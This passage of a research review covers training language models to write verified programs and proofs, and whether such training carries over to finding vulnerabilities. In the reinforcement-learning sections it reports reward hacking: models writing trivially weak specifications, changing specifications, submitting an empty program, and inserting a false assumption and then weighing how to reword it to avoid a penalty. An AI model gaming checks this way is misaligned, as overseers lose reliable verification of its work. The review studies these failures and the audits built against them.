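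The SAFE row is the most relevant to offensive skill. Training on SAFE's data raised the score on small programs from 3% to 65% but lowered it on systems code from 10% to 6%. Both tests used the same language and verifier. If proof training can fail to carry over from one kind of Verus proof to another, we shouldn't assume that it carries over to finding vulnerabilities. However, the datasets differ in size, source and style, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

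### Learning from the model's own verified answers

A verifier also lets a model produce its own training data, because the verifier can pick out the correct answers. AlphaVerus, by Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, is a borderline case because it improves the prompt without changing the model's weights. The model translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the translations that pass the verifier become examples in the prompt for later attempts.

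SAFE changes the model's weights. Di and colleagues report that it started with about 21,000 small Rust programs and turned about 10,000 of them into verified programs over successive rounds, each building on the proofs that had passed before. The number of starting programs limited how many verified programs it could produce.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, removed that limit by having a model invent new problems as well. The trained model, PSV-Verus, starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and each round of training has four steps:

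1. The solver tries every specification in the pool ten times, and Verus checks the answers.
2. The share of attempts that pass gives each problem a difficulty label. A problem is easy if at least 80% pass, medium from 20%, hard below that, and impossible if none do.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on one verified answer per solved problem, which gives the next solver.
4. A second model, the proposer, sees 12 problems with their labels and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty. These join the pool.

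PSV-Verus and its main control both began with 274 specifications translated from Dafny and went through the same training, except that the control never got new problems. Wilf and colleagues tested them on two sets of verified programming exercises that neither had trained on. On the 78 exercises from MBPP, a collection of basic programming tasks, PSV-Verus solved 25.3% at the first attempt and the control solved 11.0%. On 85 functions from HumanEval, a similar collection, PSV-Verus solved 16.2% and the control 11.0%. Prompting in the style of AlphaVerus solved 6.5% on MBPP and 7.2% on HumanEval.

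Another version of PSV-Verus trained on all its own answers, right or wrong, and scored 11.3% on MBPP and 7.8% on HumanEval. Inventing thousands of new problems therefore brought almost no benefit unless the verifier also filtered the answers. Wilf and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds, so this is unusually solid evidence that verification itself contributes, beyond the effect of extra text in the right language. The model is very small, though, and even after training it failed most of the exercises it had not seen.

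Wilf and colleagues call formal verification a reward that cannot be exploited, but this is true only for a given specification. Their filter checks that an invented specification is well formed, and a trivial one would pass that check. This does not affect the test scores, because the test specifications came from elsewhere, but some of the training problems may have taught the solver very little.

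### Reinforcement learning and weak specifications

The experiments described so far trained the model to imitate successful answers. Yan and colleagues instead used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It samples a group of answers to the same task, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the better answers more likely.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen models from 0.5B to 14B parameters to write specifications and proof annotations for finished Dafny programs. They fine-tuned the models briefly on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had annotated, then began reinforcement learning with a reward for programs that compile and verify.

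The verified rate rose sharply, and the specifications became trivial. One program has to find a marked cell in a grid. Claude's reference specification guaranteed that the returned position is inside the grid and contains the mark. The trained model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the grid's size. Dafny accepted this because it is true, but it doesn't show whether the program found the mark.

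Yan and colleagues' remedy was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If *GT* is the reference specification and *GEN* the generated one, Dafny has to prove two statements:

GT_pre ⇒ GEN_pre

GT_pre ⇒ (GEN_post ⇒ GT_post)

A generated specification passes the first test if it covers every input that the reference covers. It passes the second if, on those inputs, its guarantees imply all of the reference's guarantees. A version of `FirstIndex` without its third postcondition would verify but fail the second test, because the two remaining postconditions do not imply the missing one. In the grid example, the model trained with this reward produced a specification that also covered grids with no marked cell, which Claude's did not.

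The table gives results on 512 held-out programs.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Fine-tuning only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | Reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | Added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

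The 0.5B model matches the verified rate of a model 28 times its size, which shows how little the rate means when a model writes its own specification. The added reward lowered the verified rate but produced better specifications at both sizes. That reward requires a reference specification, and a weak one would be easy to match. Claude generated all the references used here.

Much of the early improvement was in syntax. Before training, the 14B model's output compiled only 5.9% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 94.3%. On 300 harder programs built by chaining several functions together, reinforcement learning raised the best 14B model's verification rate to 14.0%, from 8.3% after fine-tuning alone, and the share of strong specifications from 4.7% to 7.7%.

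The models in Tan's MIT thesis also learned to exploit weak specifications. Comparing the model's specification with the task's original will not catch the problem if the original is weak. The tasks need checking before training starts, for example by testing them with deliberately wrong answers, as Bakšys and colleagues did.

### A reward for partial proofs

Another weakness of rewarding a model for passing the verifier is that most early attempts at a hard task fail. If every answer in a group gets zero, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by basing the reward on the verifier's error messages and auditing for cheating.

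They trained models on annotation repair, the annotation task described earlier, and on code generation, which Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding. In both tasks, the model works as an agent that can run the verifier, execute the program, audit its own answer and submit any number of times within its 20 turns, and its best submission counts.

Before an attempt begins, the software counts how many proof obligations of each kind the task contains. Call the number of kind *c* N_c, and let e_c be the number of failures of that kind that the verifier reports for the model's answer. The share proved is

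r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average over the kinds that occur in the task:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two preconditions, and an attempt proves three of the postconditions and both preconditions. The shares are 0.75 and 1, so

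Ω = (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 1.25 / 1.5 ≈ 0.83

The weights are unequal because, with equal weights, a program that compiled but had meaningless invariants scored about as well as one that proved its postcondition for a simple case. Counting the obligations in advance prevents a model from earning credit by adding the invariant `true` and proving it.

For annotation repair, the weights change to 1.0 for invariants and 0.5 for postconditions, and the count also includes what Ma and colleagues call hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model is not shown. The software inserts each probe into the model's answer as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. For `FirstIndex`, the second invariant could serve as a probe. Ma and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the reference annotations because they were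 provable without any help, which left most DafnyBench tasks with no probes.

The full score of a submission is

s = Ω − λ_audit·[audit failed] − λ_proof·[proof check failed] + β·[verified and proof intact]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The constants are λ_audit = 1, λ_proof = 3 and β = 2. The audit fails if the model has changed the specification, in which case it also loses the bonus for verifying. The proof check fails if the model has told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. The result is a strict ranking:

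| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed what it should have proved | −2 or less |

The attempt in the example would score 0.83, and finishing the last postcondition would take it to 3. So partial proofs give the model something to learn from early on, but a complete proof is always worth much more. Training then uses GRPO. For the largest model it samples eight complete attempts at a task, and an attempt with reward r_i gets the advantage

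A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the group. Eight failed attempts with ratios between 0.2 and 0.8 would still get different advantages. Under a pass-or-fail reward they would all get zero.

For code generation, Ma and colleagues also use an assistant model, which they first train on annotation repair and then freeze its weights. Whenever the main model submits a program, the assistant replaces the annotations with its own, and the better of the two versions counts.

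### Results and control arms

Ma and colleagues trained their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about five sixths of DafnyBench and tested it on the remaining programs, 124 for code generation and 129 for annotation repair. They also tested two Claude models on the same programs with the same tools.

| Model and training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 35B, untrained | 66.1% | 67.4% |
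| Qwen 35B, fine-tuned on reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 35B, pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 35B, graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% | 95.4% |

The pass-or-fail run is a proper control because it used the same environment, settings and number of training steps as the graded-reward run, and its specialist was also trained with the pass-or-fail reward. In code generation, the pass-or-fail model solved 88 of the 124 programs and the graded-reward model solved 116, a gap much too large to be sampling noise. In annotation repair, their totals differed by only two programs. Grading partial proofs seems to matter mainly when the model also has to write the code.

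Ma and colleagues tested the model every five training steps and reported its best result on the same held-out programs, which tends to inflate the trained models' scores. This affects all the Qwen training runs alike, so the gap between the two rewards should mostly remain. The comparison with Claude is less fair because Claude's score is not the best of many versions, and a lead of one program over Sonnet 4.6 is not meaningful. The model reached 93.5% with the specialist's help and 88.7%, or six programs fewer, without it.

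Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reference proofs left their model worse than no training, whereas Bakšys and colleagues got large gains from fine-tuning. This could be because Bakšys and colleagues started with a much weaker model, which had more to learn about Dafny, and included many repairs in their examples. Ma and colleagues trained only on finished answers, then tested the model as an agent that has to respond to errors. They suggest that a finished proof does not show which repair to try next. Training on single answers may also have damaged the model's use of tools, in which case the result is weak evidence about training on proofs.

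The trained model matched Claude at code generation but trailed Sonnet 4.6 by 14 points and Opus 4.7 by almost 19 at annotation repair. Ma and colleagues conclude that it still falls short in proof skill rather than coding. The gap may also reflect the difficulty of understanding a program that somebody else wrote, which annotation repair requires. By contrast, a model that writes its own code can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove. Searching for vulnerabilities also requires understanding other people's code, so the annotation repair score is probably more relevant to security than the code generation score.

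Smaller models gained less. In code generation, the 1.7B model went from 13.9% to 27.0% and the 14B model from 41.8% to 50.0%. The 1.7B model's annotation-repair score rose from 10.5% to 22.6%, but some of what it learned must have been how to attempt the task at all. If about a quarter of the held-out programs verify with no annotations, as in DafnyBench overall, the model would have scored higher both before and after training by returning every program unchanged.

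The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, uses Nagini, a verifier for Python. It takes 500 resolved issues from well-known Python projects and pairs each with a Nagini program that captures the behaviour the fix requires. Its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench. On 109 held-out tasks, the 35B model's success rate at generating code rose from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the specialist. Opus 4.7 scored 97.3%.

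The 35B model's score for annotation repair on SWE-Proof rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. No smaller model got above 3.4%, even when Ma and colleagues trained the 14B model for longer. The 35B model started with almost no complete proofs to learn from, so this run is good evidence that partial credit can get training started, although it had no pass-or-fail control arm. The proofs also cover a model of the required behaviour, not the project's own code, but Ma and colleagues report separate gains on repository patches and on a language absent from training.

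### What the model did differently

Ma and colleagues found that, in DafnyBench code generation, the share of programs the 35B model solved with its first submission rose from 53% early in training to 67% late. When the first submission failed, the model's chance of eventually succeeding rose from 38% to 54%. Early in training, the model gave up after a failed submission in 9% to 17% of cases, depending on the task, and by the end it almost never did.

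So the model became both more accurate and more persistent, and a verified rate combines the two improvements. The distinction matters for offensive skill because persistence could help an attacker with any long task, but it requires no new understanding of programs, and training on other long tasks might produce it just as well.

Cheating also declined with training. Untrained models changed the specification in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on their size, and for the 35B model the rate fell to nearly zero after training. The audit was necessary because Dafny could verify a submission that cheated, as it did in one recorded attempt when the model submitted an essentially empty program.

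In another attempt, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model recognised this, then inserted an assumption to get past the verifier, and the proof check penalised it. On the next turn, it considered whether wording the assumption differently would avoid the penalty. It had no way to report the flaw in the task and no reward for finding it. This is a single episode, but it fits the earlier concern that proof training may not encourage a model to look for flaws.

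### Causes and missing outcomes

Each of these projects compares models that started from the same weights, so the training did raise the verified rates. The control arms also show some of the causes, such as the verifier's filtering in PSV-Verus and partial credit in code generation. But they cannot show whether proofs were essential, because no control arm had the same amount of practice on ordinary programming, for example with unit tests as the reward and no proofs. So part of the improvement could come from extra practice at writing code, reading error messages and revising.

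This gap matters little for training a better proof writer, but it is a serious problem for learning whether proof training makes a model a better attacker, because ordinary programming practice might also improve offensive skill.

These studies measure verification rates, specification strength, cost and, for Ma and colleagues, fixes to real software issues. None of these measures shows whether a model can find or exploit an unknown flaw in someone else's program. Yan and colleagues come closest to testing this, with a small study of six common Python bugs translated into Dafny. Their trained model wrote meaningful specifications for all six. In three cases, Dafny rejected the program because the bug made the intended behaviour impossible to prove. In the other three, the specification verified, typically after exposing a hidden requirement, such as a nonzero divisor.

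This is a plausible way for proof training to help a model find bugs, since a model that can infer what code should do can use the verifier to find where it doesn't. But six examples are very few, the researchers knew that every program had a bug, and they did not report how the untrained model would have done. The result also depends on the verifier, so it provides little evidence about what the model could find by reading code alone.

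Yan and colleagues and Wilf and colleagues have both released their trained models, so anyone could run an existing vulnerability-discovery test on these models and on the Qwen models they started from. However, models with 14 billion parameters or fewer may find too few vulnerabilities, with or without proof training, for the comparison to be informative.

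## Training models for Isabelle, Rocq, F* and Lean

A model has to write more of the proof in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, and to a lesser extent in F*, than in Dafny and Verus, so training it for the first four is closer to training it to prove theorems.

### Working from goals

The Lean code below defines `FirstIndex` again, this time as a recursive function on a list. It then proves part of the first postcondition, that the answer never exceeds the length of the list.

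```
def firstIndex (v : Int) : List Int → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: rest => if x = v then 0 else firstIndex v rest + 1

theorem firstIndex_le (v : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    firstIndex v xs ≤ xs.length := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [firstIndex]
  | cons x rest ih =>
    simp only [firstIndex, List.length_cons]
    split
    · omega
    · omega
```

The `induction` line creates two goals, one for the empty list and one for a list that starts with `x`. For the longer list, Lean supplies the assumption `ih`, that the claim already holds for `rest`. The `split` line separates the case where `x` equals `v` from the case where it doesn't. In the latter case, the essential part of what Lean displays is:

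```
ih : firstIndex v rest ≤ rest.length
⊢ firstIndex v rest + 1 ≤ rest.length + 1
```

The proof can use the top line and must still establish the bottom line. A model trained to predict single steps reads this text and proposes a tactic, such as `omega`, which proves simple arithmetic facts. Lean runs the tactic and returns new goals, an error or a message that no goals remain. A search program can try many tactics at each goal and extend several partial proofs at once. A model can instead write the whole proof at once. This needs far fewer calls to Lean, but the model has to predict how each step will change the goals.

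In Dafny, the same bound needs only one invariant, and the solver finds the argument without showing it. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) point out in *WybeCoder* that a failed solver run gives little guidance on what to change. An unproved goal is more informative. If the available facts are too weak to prove it, the program needs a stronger invariant, and if the goal is false, it needs a weaker one. Practice with goals might therefore teach a model more about where an argument fails, though none of the studies below tests this.

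### Isabelle: Baldur and Selene

Early systems mostly predicted proofs one step at a time. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) showed that a model could write whole proofs. The researchers fine-tuned Minerva, a language model trained on mathematics, on PISA, a collection of 183,000 Isabelle theorems. Baldur proved 47.9% of 6,336 test theorems, compared with 39.0% for earlier search-based systems. Together with Thor, which combines a model with search and outside provers, it proved 65.7%.

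First and colleagues also trained a repair model to write a new proof from a theorem, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message. In one example, Baldur began an induction on a set without first separating finite sets from infinite ones, and Isabelle reported that it could not find a suitable induction rule. Repair solved 1.5% more of the theorems than fresh attempts using the same amount of computation. Showing the model the text just before the theorem helped more, raising the score from 40.7% to 47.5%.

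Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024), in *Selene*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on proofs from seL4, the verified operating system kernel. They prompted the models with five example proofs and did no training. Within five attempts, GPT-4 proved 52% of the lemmas that have a one-line human proof, 12.5% of those with two to six lines and 1.7% of those with seven to twenty. Over half of its errors were reasoning errors, and most of the others were citations of facts that do not exist in seL4.

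### A trained search for seL4

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B on proofs from seL4. These proofs are mostly lists of tactics that do not show the goals in between, so the researchers replayed 26,081 proofs in Isabelle and recorded the goals before each step. This gave them 181,887 pairs of goals and next steps for training.

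One seL4 theorem is that swapping two capabilities, the tokens that grant access to kernel objects, leaves no dangling pointers. The three-step human proof unfolds the definition of the swap, applies the `wp` tactic with one existing lemma, and finishes. `wp` works backwards from a postcondition to what must hold beforehand. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 recognised the setting but failed to prove the theorem, because they misused `wp` or cited lemmas that do not exist.

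The trained model works inside a search with five stages:

1. The model proposes 128 next steps for each of up to five promising proof states. A proof state is the full list of goals left at some point in a proof.
2. Isabelle runs the steps. If it rejects one, fixed rules try a different tactic or replace a non-existent lemma with one that has a similar name.
3. Two tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, look for counterexamples. The search drops any state that is false or duplicates another.
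4. The search ranks the remaining states and returns to the first stage with the best ones.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, which connects Isabelle to outside provers, tries the 16 best states.

The ranking uses the model's confidence in the steps that led to a state. For a path of *L* steps with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the score is

(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L

A two-step path with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 scores about −1.50, which is higher than the −1.61 for a single step with probability 0.2. Without the division by the number of steps, the two-step path would score −3.00 and rank below the single step, so the search would rarely get far into a long proof.

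With Mistral-7B, the system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. The paper's later count of 692 failures implies a rate closer to 76%. On theorems from three parts of seL4 not used in training, the system proved 69.8%, compared with 40.9% for Sledgehammer.

The human proofs of the solved theorems contain 6,235 lines, or 36.2% of all the proof lines in the test. This is far below 77.6% because the system mostly solves theorems with short proofs. It succeeds about 20% of the time when the human proof exceeds ten lines. The 36.2% figure is probably a better guide to the labour saved, since long proofs take experts the most time. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save 71.1% of expert effort if a person wrote the beginning of each proof. But they simulated this by supplying the opening lines of finished proofs, so the estimate assumes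 that the person never starts in the wrong direction.

They then ran the system without further training on three other Isabelle projects: a model of x86 processor instructions, a formalisation of floating-point arithmetic and a verified SAT solver. They also tested it on Code2Inv, a set of loop invariants that they translated into Isabelle. It did best on the x86 project, with a success rate 32.5% higher than the baselines. The researchers attribute this to the project's similarity to seL4. On the other three sets, the average relative improvement was 36.9%. These results are for the whole system, including Sledgehammer, so they do not show how much of the trained model's own skill carried over.

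### How much the training contributed on seL4

To separate training from search, He and colleagues replaced their trained model with DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger general-purpose model, on 200 random theorems. They added the other components one at a time:

| Set-up | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With tree search and retrieved examples | 33.0% |
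| With tree search, retrieved examples and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small trained model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Search, retrieval and outside provers therefore raised an untrained model's score from 5.5% to 52%. A more direct test compared each model before and after training, with the same search and no Sledgehammer. Mistral-7B rose from 0.0% to 59.8% and Qwen3-1.7B from 0.1% to 57.1%.

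This is strong evidence that training mattered, but it does not show that the models learned to reason better. A model that does not know the names of seL4's lemmas would score near zero however well it reasoned, and the two trained models scored almost the same despite a fourfold difference in size. Not knowing the right names remained the main obstacle after training. About 61% of the errors on validation theorems that the system failed to prove came from citing a lemma, method or constant that does not exist.

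The search also used QuickCheck and Nitpick, rather than the model, to identify false goals, which is the work most relevant to finding vulnerabilities. The model got no practice at recognising false goals, because all its training goals came from finished proofs and were therefore provable. For one theorem about integer overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of the goals left after removing duplicates, 52.3% had counterexamples.

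*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a model trained to write whole seL4 proofs. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B explain about 200,000 proof steps, given the goals before and after each one, then trained the same model to write proofs interleaved with such explanations. AutoReal-Prover proved 51.7% of 660 theorems within 256 attempts and 37.1% within five.

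That test supplied the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, so the model did not have to find them. On a subset of 105 theorems, the untrained model proved one without this help and six with it, while the trained model proved 24 without it and 57 with it. The combined gain from training and help was much larger than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because the right lemmas are of little use to a model that cannot apply them.

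AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.9% of 451 theorems from three cryptography-related projects, although its fine-tuning data came from seL4. Here too, the prompts included the right lemmas. The result shows that the model is useful outside seL4, but there is no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training on seL4 helped.

### Rocq: learning from nearby proofs

Rocq has more training data available. For *Rango*, Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (2024) first collected 196,929 theorems from 2,226 GitHub projects into a dataset called CoqStoq. They then fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Coder model with only 1.3 billion parameters to predict the next tactic.

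Before each proof step, Rango searches the current project for proofs that passed through a similar goal and for lemmas that might apply. It measures similarity by shared names, giving less weight to common ones. In one example from CompCert, a verified C compiler, Rango must prove that two successive mappings of values in memory can be combined into one. It finds a proof of the same fact for a simpler kind of value and copies the opening. A few steps later, it finds another proof that shows how to apply this kind of lemma and uses it to finish. Rango samples steps until Rocq reports an error, then starts again, for up to ten minutes.

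Thompson and colleagues presented Rango in April 2025. It proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from projects that were not in its fine-tuning data, including 32.5% of 6,091 from CompCert. Tactician, an older tool that reuses steps from similar goals without a language model, proved 24.8%. To check for memorised answers, the team also tested Rango on two projects that began after the cutoff for DeepSeek-Coder's original training data, and it proved a similar 30.1%.

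The retrieved proofs account for much of this. On a sample of 500 theorems, Rango proved 30.0% with both retrieved proofs and lemmas, 29.0% without the lemmas and 20.4% without the proofs. Thompson and colleagues also trained versions on other files from the same projects as the test theorems. This raised the score from 17.8% to 25.4% without any retrieval, but only from 32.0% to 36.8% with it. Retrieval thus supplies part of what a model would otherwise have to store in its weights. All these versions were fine-tuned, so the comparisons do not measure how much fine-tuning itself helped.

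Prompting alone gave a similar result on FSCQ, a file system verified in Rocq. He and colleagues report that an earlier study, LLM4FSCQ, covered 38% of FSCQ's proofs using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two percentages come from different projects and methods, so they do not show that prompting is better.

### F*: writing the program and proof together

In F*, a program's type is its specification. A type can require a function to return an integer, or to return a sorted rearrangement of its input. The model writes a definition with the required type, adding lemmas where needed, and F* passes most of the resulting proof obligations to Z3.

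Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, assembled 600,000 lines of F* from eight open-source projects. Some of this code runs in Windows, Linux and Firefox. The dataset has about 32,000 definitions, and for each the task is to write the definition given its type and some surrounding code. The researchers fine-tuned three small models and compared them with prompted GPT models. The table shows the share solved within ten attempts, with no error feedback:

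| Model | New files from training projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| StarCoder (15.5B), prompted | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 44.0% | 32.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), prompted | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 31.1% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning helped on projects absent from training, so the models learned more than patterns specific to a few codebases. Before training, most of the small models' errors were in syntax; afterwards, as on seL4, the most common error was using names that did not exist.

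The scores combine tasks of very different difficulty. If the task is to write a function that takes a natural number and returns a natural number, F* would accept a definition that always returns 42, whereas a definition that proves a lemma has to establish exactly that lemma. Every model did best on the simplest types and worst on lemmas, so a single percentage overstates their skill at proof.

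Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, addressed the shortage of F* code by generating more. They used language models to generate new definitions within existing projects and checked them with F*. When a definition failed, they kept the error message and a correct version as a repair exercise. They added programming exercises in other languages and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the combined data to make PoPilot.

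On 1,000 held-out definitions from real projects, with five attempts and five repairs, PoPilot solved 39.4% and GPT-4o solved 23.9%. The 64% in the paper's title is the relative difference between these two scores. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model solved 24.4%. Training it only on existing human-written definitions raised this to 31.7%, so the generated exercises and the added programming data account for about half of PoPilot's gain over the original model.

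Two of the paper's comparisons bear on whether proof and security skills overlap. The first shows that ordinary programming data improved F* scores. On a separate test of short generated problems, a smaller model trained on 54,000 F* examples solved 42%, and adding 80,000 general coding examples raised this to 52%. The larger mixture also meant more training, so quantity may explain part of the gain, but some coding skill evidently carries over to proofs. Whether training on proofs improves other work with code needs a separate test.

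Second, the kind of error in the training data mattered. PoPilot got better at fixing its own failures when it was trained to repair mistakes that language models had made, but not when it was trained to repair correct programs that the researchers had broken automatically, for instance by deleting a branch. If finding bugs works the same way, planted bugs could be a poor substitute for real ones in training exercises.

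### Lean: WybeCoder and Leanstral

WybeCoder, by Gloeckle and colleagues, organises general-purpose models without further training. It uses Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier inside Lean. The model receives a specification and writes a program with loops and invariants. A solver attempts the proof obligations, and the model proves in Lean any that the solver leaves unproved. In one version, separate agents work on separate goals. An agent that judges its goal unprovable can request a change to the program, and proofs of unaffected goals carry over to the new version.

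The researchers translated two Lean benchmarks, Verina and Clever, into Velvet. With 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of Verina and 62.1% of the translated Clever. People divided the sorting algorithm Heapsort into three specified parts, and the multi-agent version then wrote and proved all three, using 357 agents. It failed on one part of Quicksort and one part of Mergesort.

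Some specifications contained the answer. One defined the count of numbers below a threshold with a Lean expression that computes it, so a model could copy the expression into its program and the proof became trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore required real loops and had a language model check for them. In one set-up, GPT-5's score fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. They say the same problem makes it hard to interpret the 96.8% that Harmonic, an AI company, reported on Verina.

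WybeCoder also let models prove that a Verina specification was impossible to satisfy, and counted these disproofs as successes. The models were not told which tasks were faulty. Twelve were, and GPT-5 gave a correct disproof in 347 of 384 cases. At Category Labs, by contrast, models spent days on false claims, and Ma and colleagues' model had no way to report an impossible task. Explicitly allowing disproofs may bring out an ability that models don't use in ordinary proof tasks. If so, an experiment on proof training should test models with and without that option.

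GPT-5 solved less of Verina when paired with Goedel Prover, a model trained to prove theorems in Lean. The combined system solved 40.7%, while GPT-5 alone solved 57.7% in the same multi-agent design with a quarter as many agents.

Leanstral, by contrast, does have specially trained weights, which Mistral AI has released. The company announced it as trained to work in realistic formal repositories rather than on isolated mathematics problems. The updated version has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6.5 billion for each token, according to the company's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*. Mistral AI's benchmark, FLTEval, is meant to move testing beyond competition mathematics. *Leanstral 1.5* reports that the update raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 21.9% to 28.9%, and within eight attempts from 31.9% to 43.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6% at seven times the cost.

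Mistral AI says it trained Leanstral 1.5 primarily for mathematics. The model solves 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam university competition, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. The evidence on software consists of two case studies. One proof, about a self-balancing search tree, took more than 2.7 million tokens. According to The Decoder's headline, the model also caught real bugs, but that is not the same as a security test. These results suggest that training on mathematics can carry over to verified code, but there is no before-and-after comparison to measure how much.

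### Scarce data, and what the weights account for

F* is the scarcest of the four languages in ordinary training data. Zhang, Wang and Sun counted 29,600 F* files in The Stack v2, a public collection of over three billion code files that includes 80.6 million in Python. Chakraborty and colleagues later extended their F* dataset to 940,000 lines and 54,000 definitions. Rocq and Isabelle each have close to 200,000 theorems in the largest datasets described here, but a single project can still be short of data. The dataset for the seL4 kernel has only 29,125 theorems, many of them about that kernel alone. Lean has a very large mathematics library but much less verified software, and Gloeckle and colleagues say large datasets of verified imperative code are only now within reach.

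Selene, LLM4FSCQ and WybeCoder used prompting, retrieval or search with existing models. Baldur, Rango and Leanstral have trained weights, but their published results do not include the same model before training. The studies that do make this comparison found large gains:

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on seL4, with search | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| AutoReal-Prover on 105 seL4 theorems, with the right lemmas supplied | 5.7% | 54.3% |
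| StarCoder on new F* projects | 6.9% | 32.9% |
| PoPilot on F* definitions | 24.4% | 39.4% |

The gain is smallest for PoPilot, whose starting model could already write some F*. The tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that much of the improvement in the other models came from learning a particular language and its lemmas. That knowledge would help little in finding a flaw in a C program. To find out whether a model learned something more general, researchers would have to test it on code in a language its proof training did not cover.

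## Whether proof training changes performance on other tasks

Collections of verified programs contain no attacks, so proof training could improve offensive skill only through transfer, which is a change in performance on kinds of tasks not included in the training. Few studies have measured transfer from proof training, and most of their tests use tasks similar to the original, such as working with a different verifier.

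### Another verifier

Ma and colleagues tested their trained 35B models, without further training, on three collections of verified programs derived from HumanEval, one each in Dafny, Nagini and Verus. They used the Dafny and Verus collections to test the model trained on DafnyBench, and the Nagini collection to test the model trained on SWE-Proof. The p-value in the table is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if training had made no difference.

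| Test | Task | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | Code generation | 67.9% | 92.4% | under 0.001 |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Annotation repair | 54.5% | 70.0% | 0.018 |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Code generation | 40.7% | 54.4% | 0.063 |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Annotation repair | 23.1% | 36.4% | 0.070 |
| HumanEval-Verus | Code generation | 17.2% | 36.6% | 0.003 |
| HumanEval-Verus | Annotation repair | 9.5% | 13.1% | 0.46 |

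The Verus results are the most interesting because the proof training included no Rust or Verus. After the training, the model solved 34 of 93 code generation tasks, up from 16. It also solved 11 of 84 annotation repair tasks, up from 8, but that gain could easily be chance.

This is still transfer between similar languages, since an invariant that works in Dafny or Verus usually has a close equivalent in the other. The model lacked the Verus syntax. On Verus code generation, 70.4% of the trained model's turns contained no action that the software could carry out, up from 51.0% before training, and the model used up its turns in 91% of attempts. It still solved twice as many tasks as before training, because the well-formed programs it submitted were correct far more often.

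Some of the other gains may come from the model learning to submit an answer. Before training, it ended between 2% and 13% of its attempts without submitting anything, depending on the test, and after training it always submitted something. On HumanEval-Nagini code generation, 11% of the earlier attempts had no submission, so this change could account for part of the 13.7-point gain. It does not explain the gain on Verus code generation, where only 2.2% of the earlier attempts had no submission. Here too, no control model was trained on ordinary programming instead, so it is unclear whether the gain required training on proofs.

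### Another subject in the same proof language

*PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 5,541 physics statements in Lean to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which already had extensive training on mathematics in the same language. With 16 attempts per theorem, the model's score on 250 held-out physics theorems rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, a gain of six theorems.

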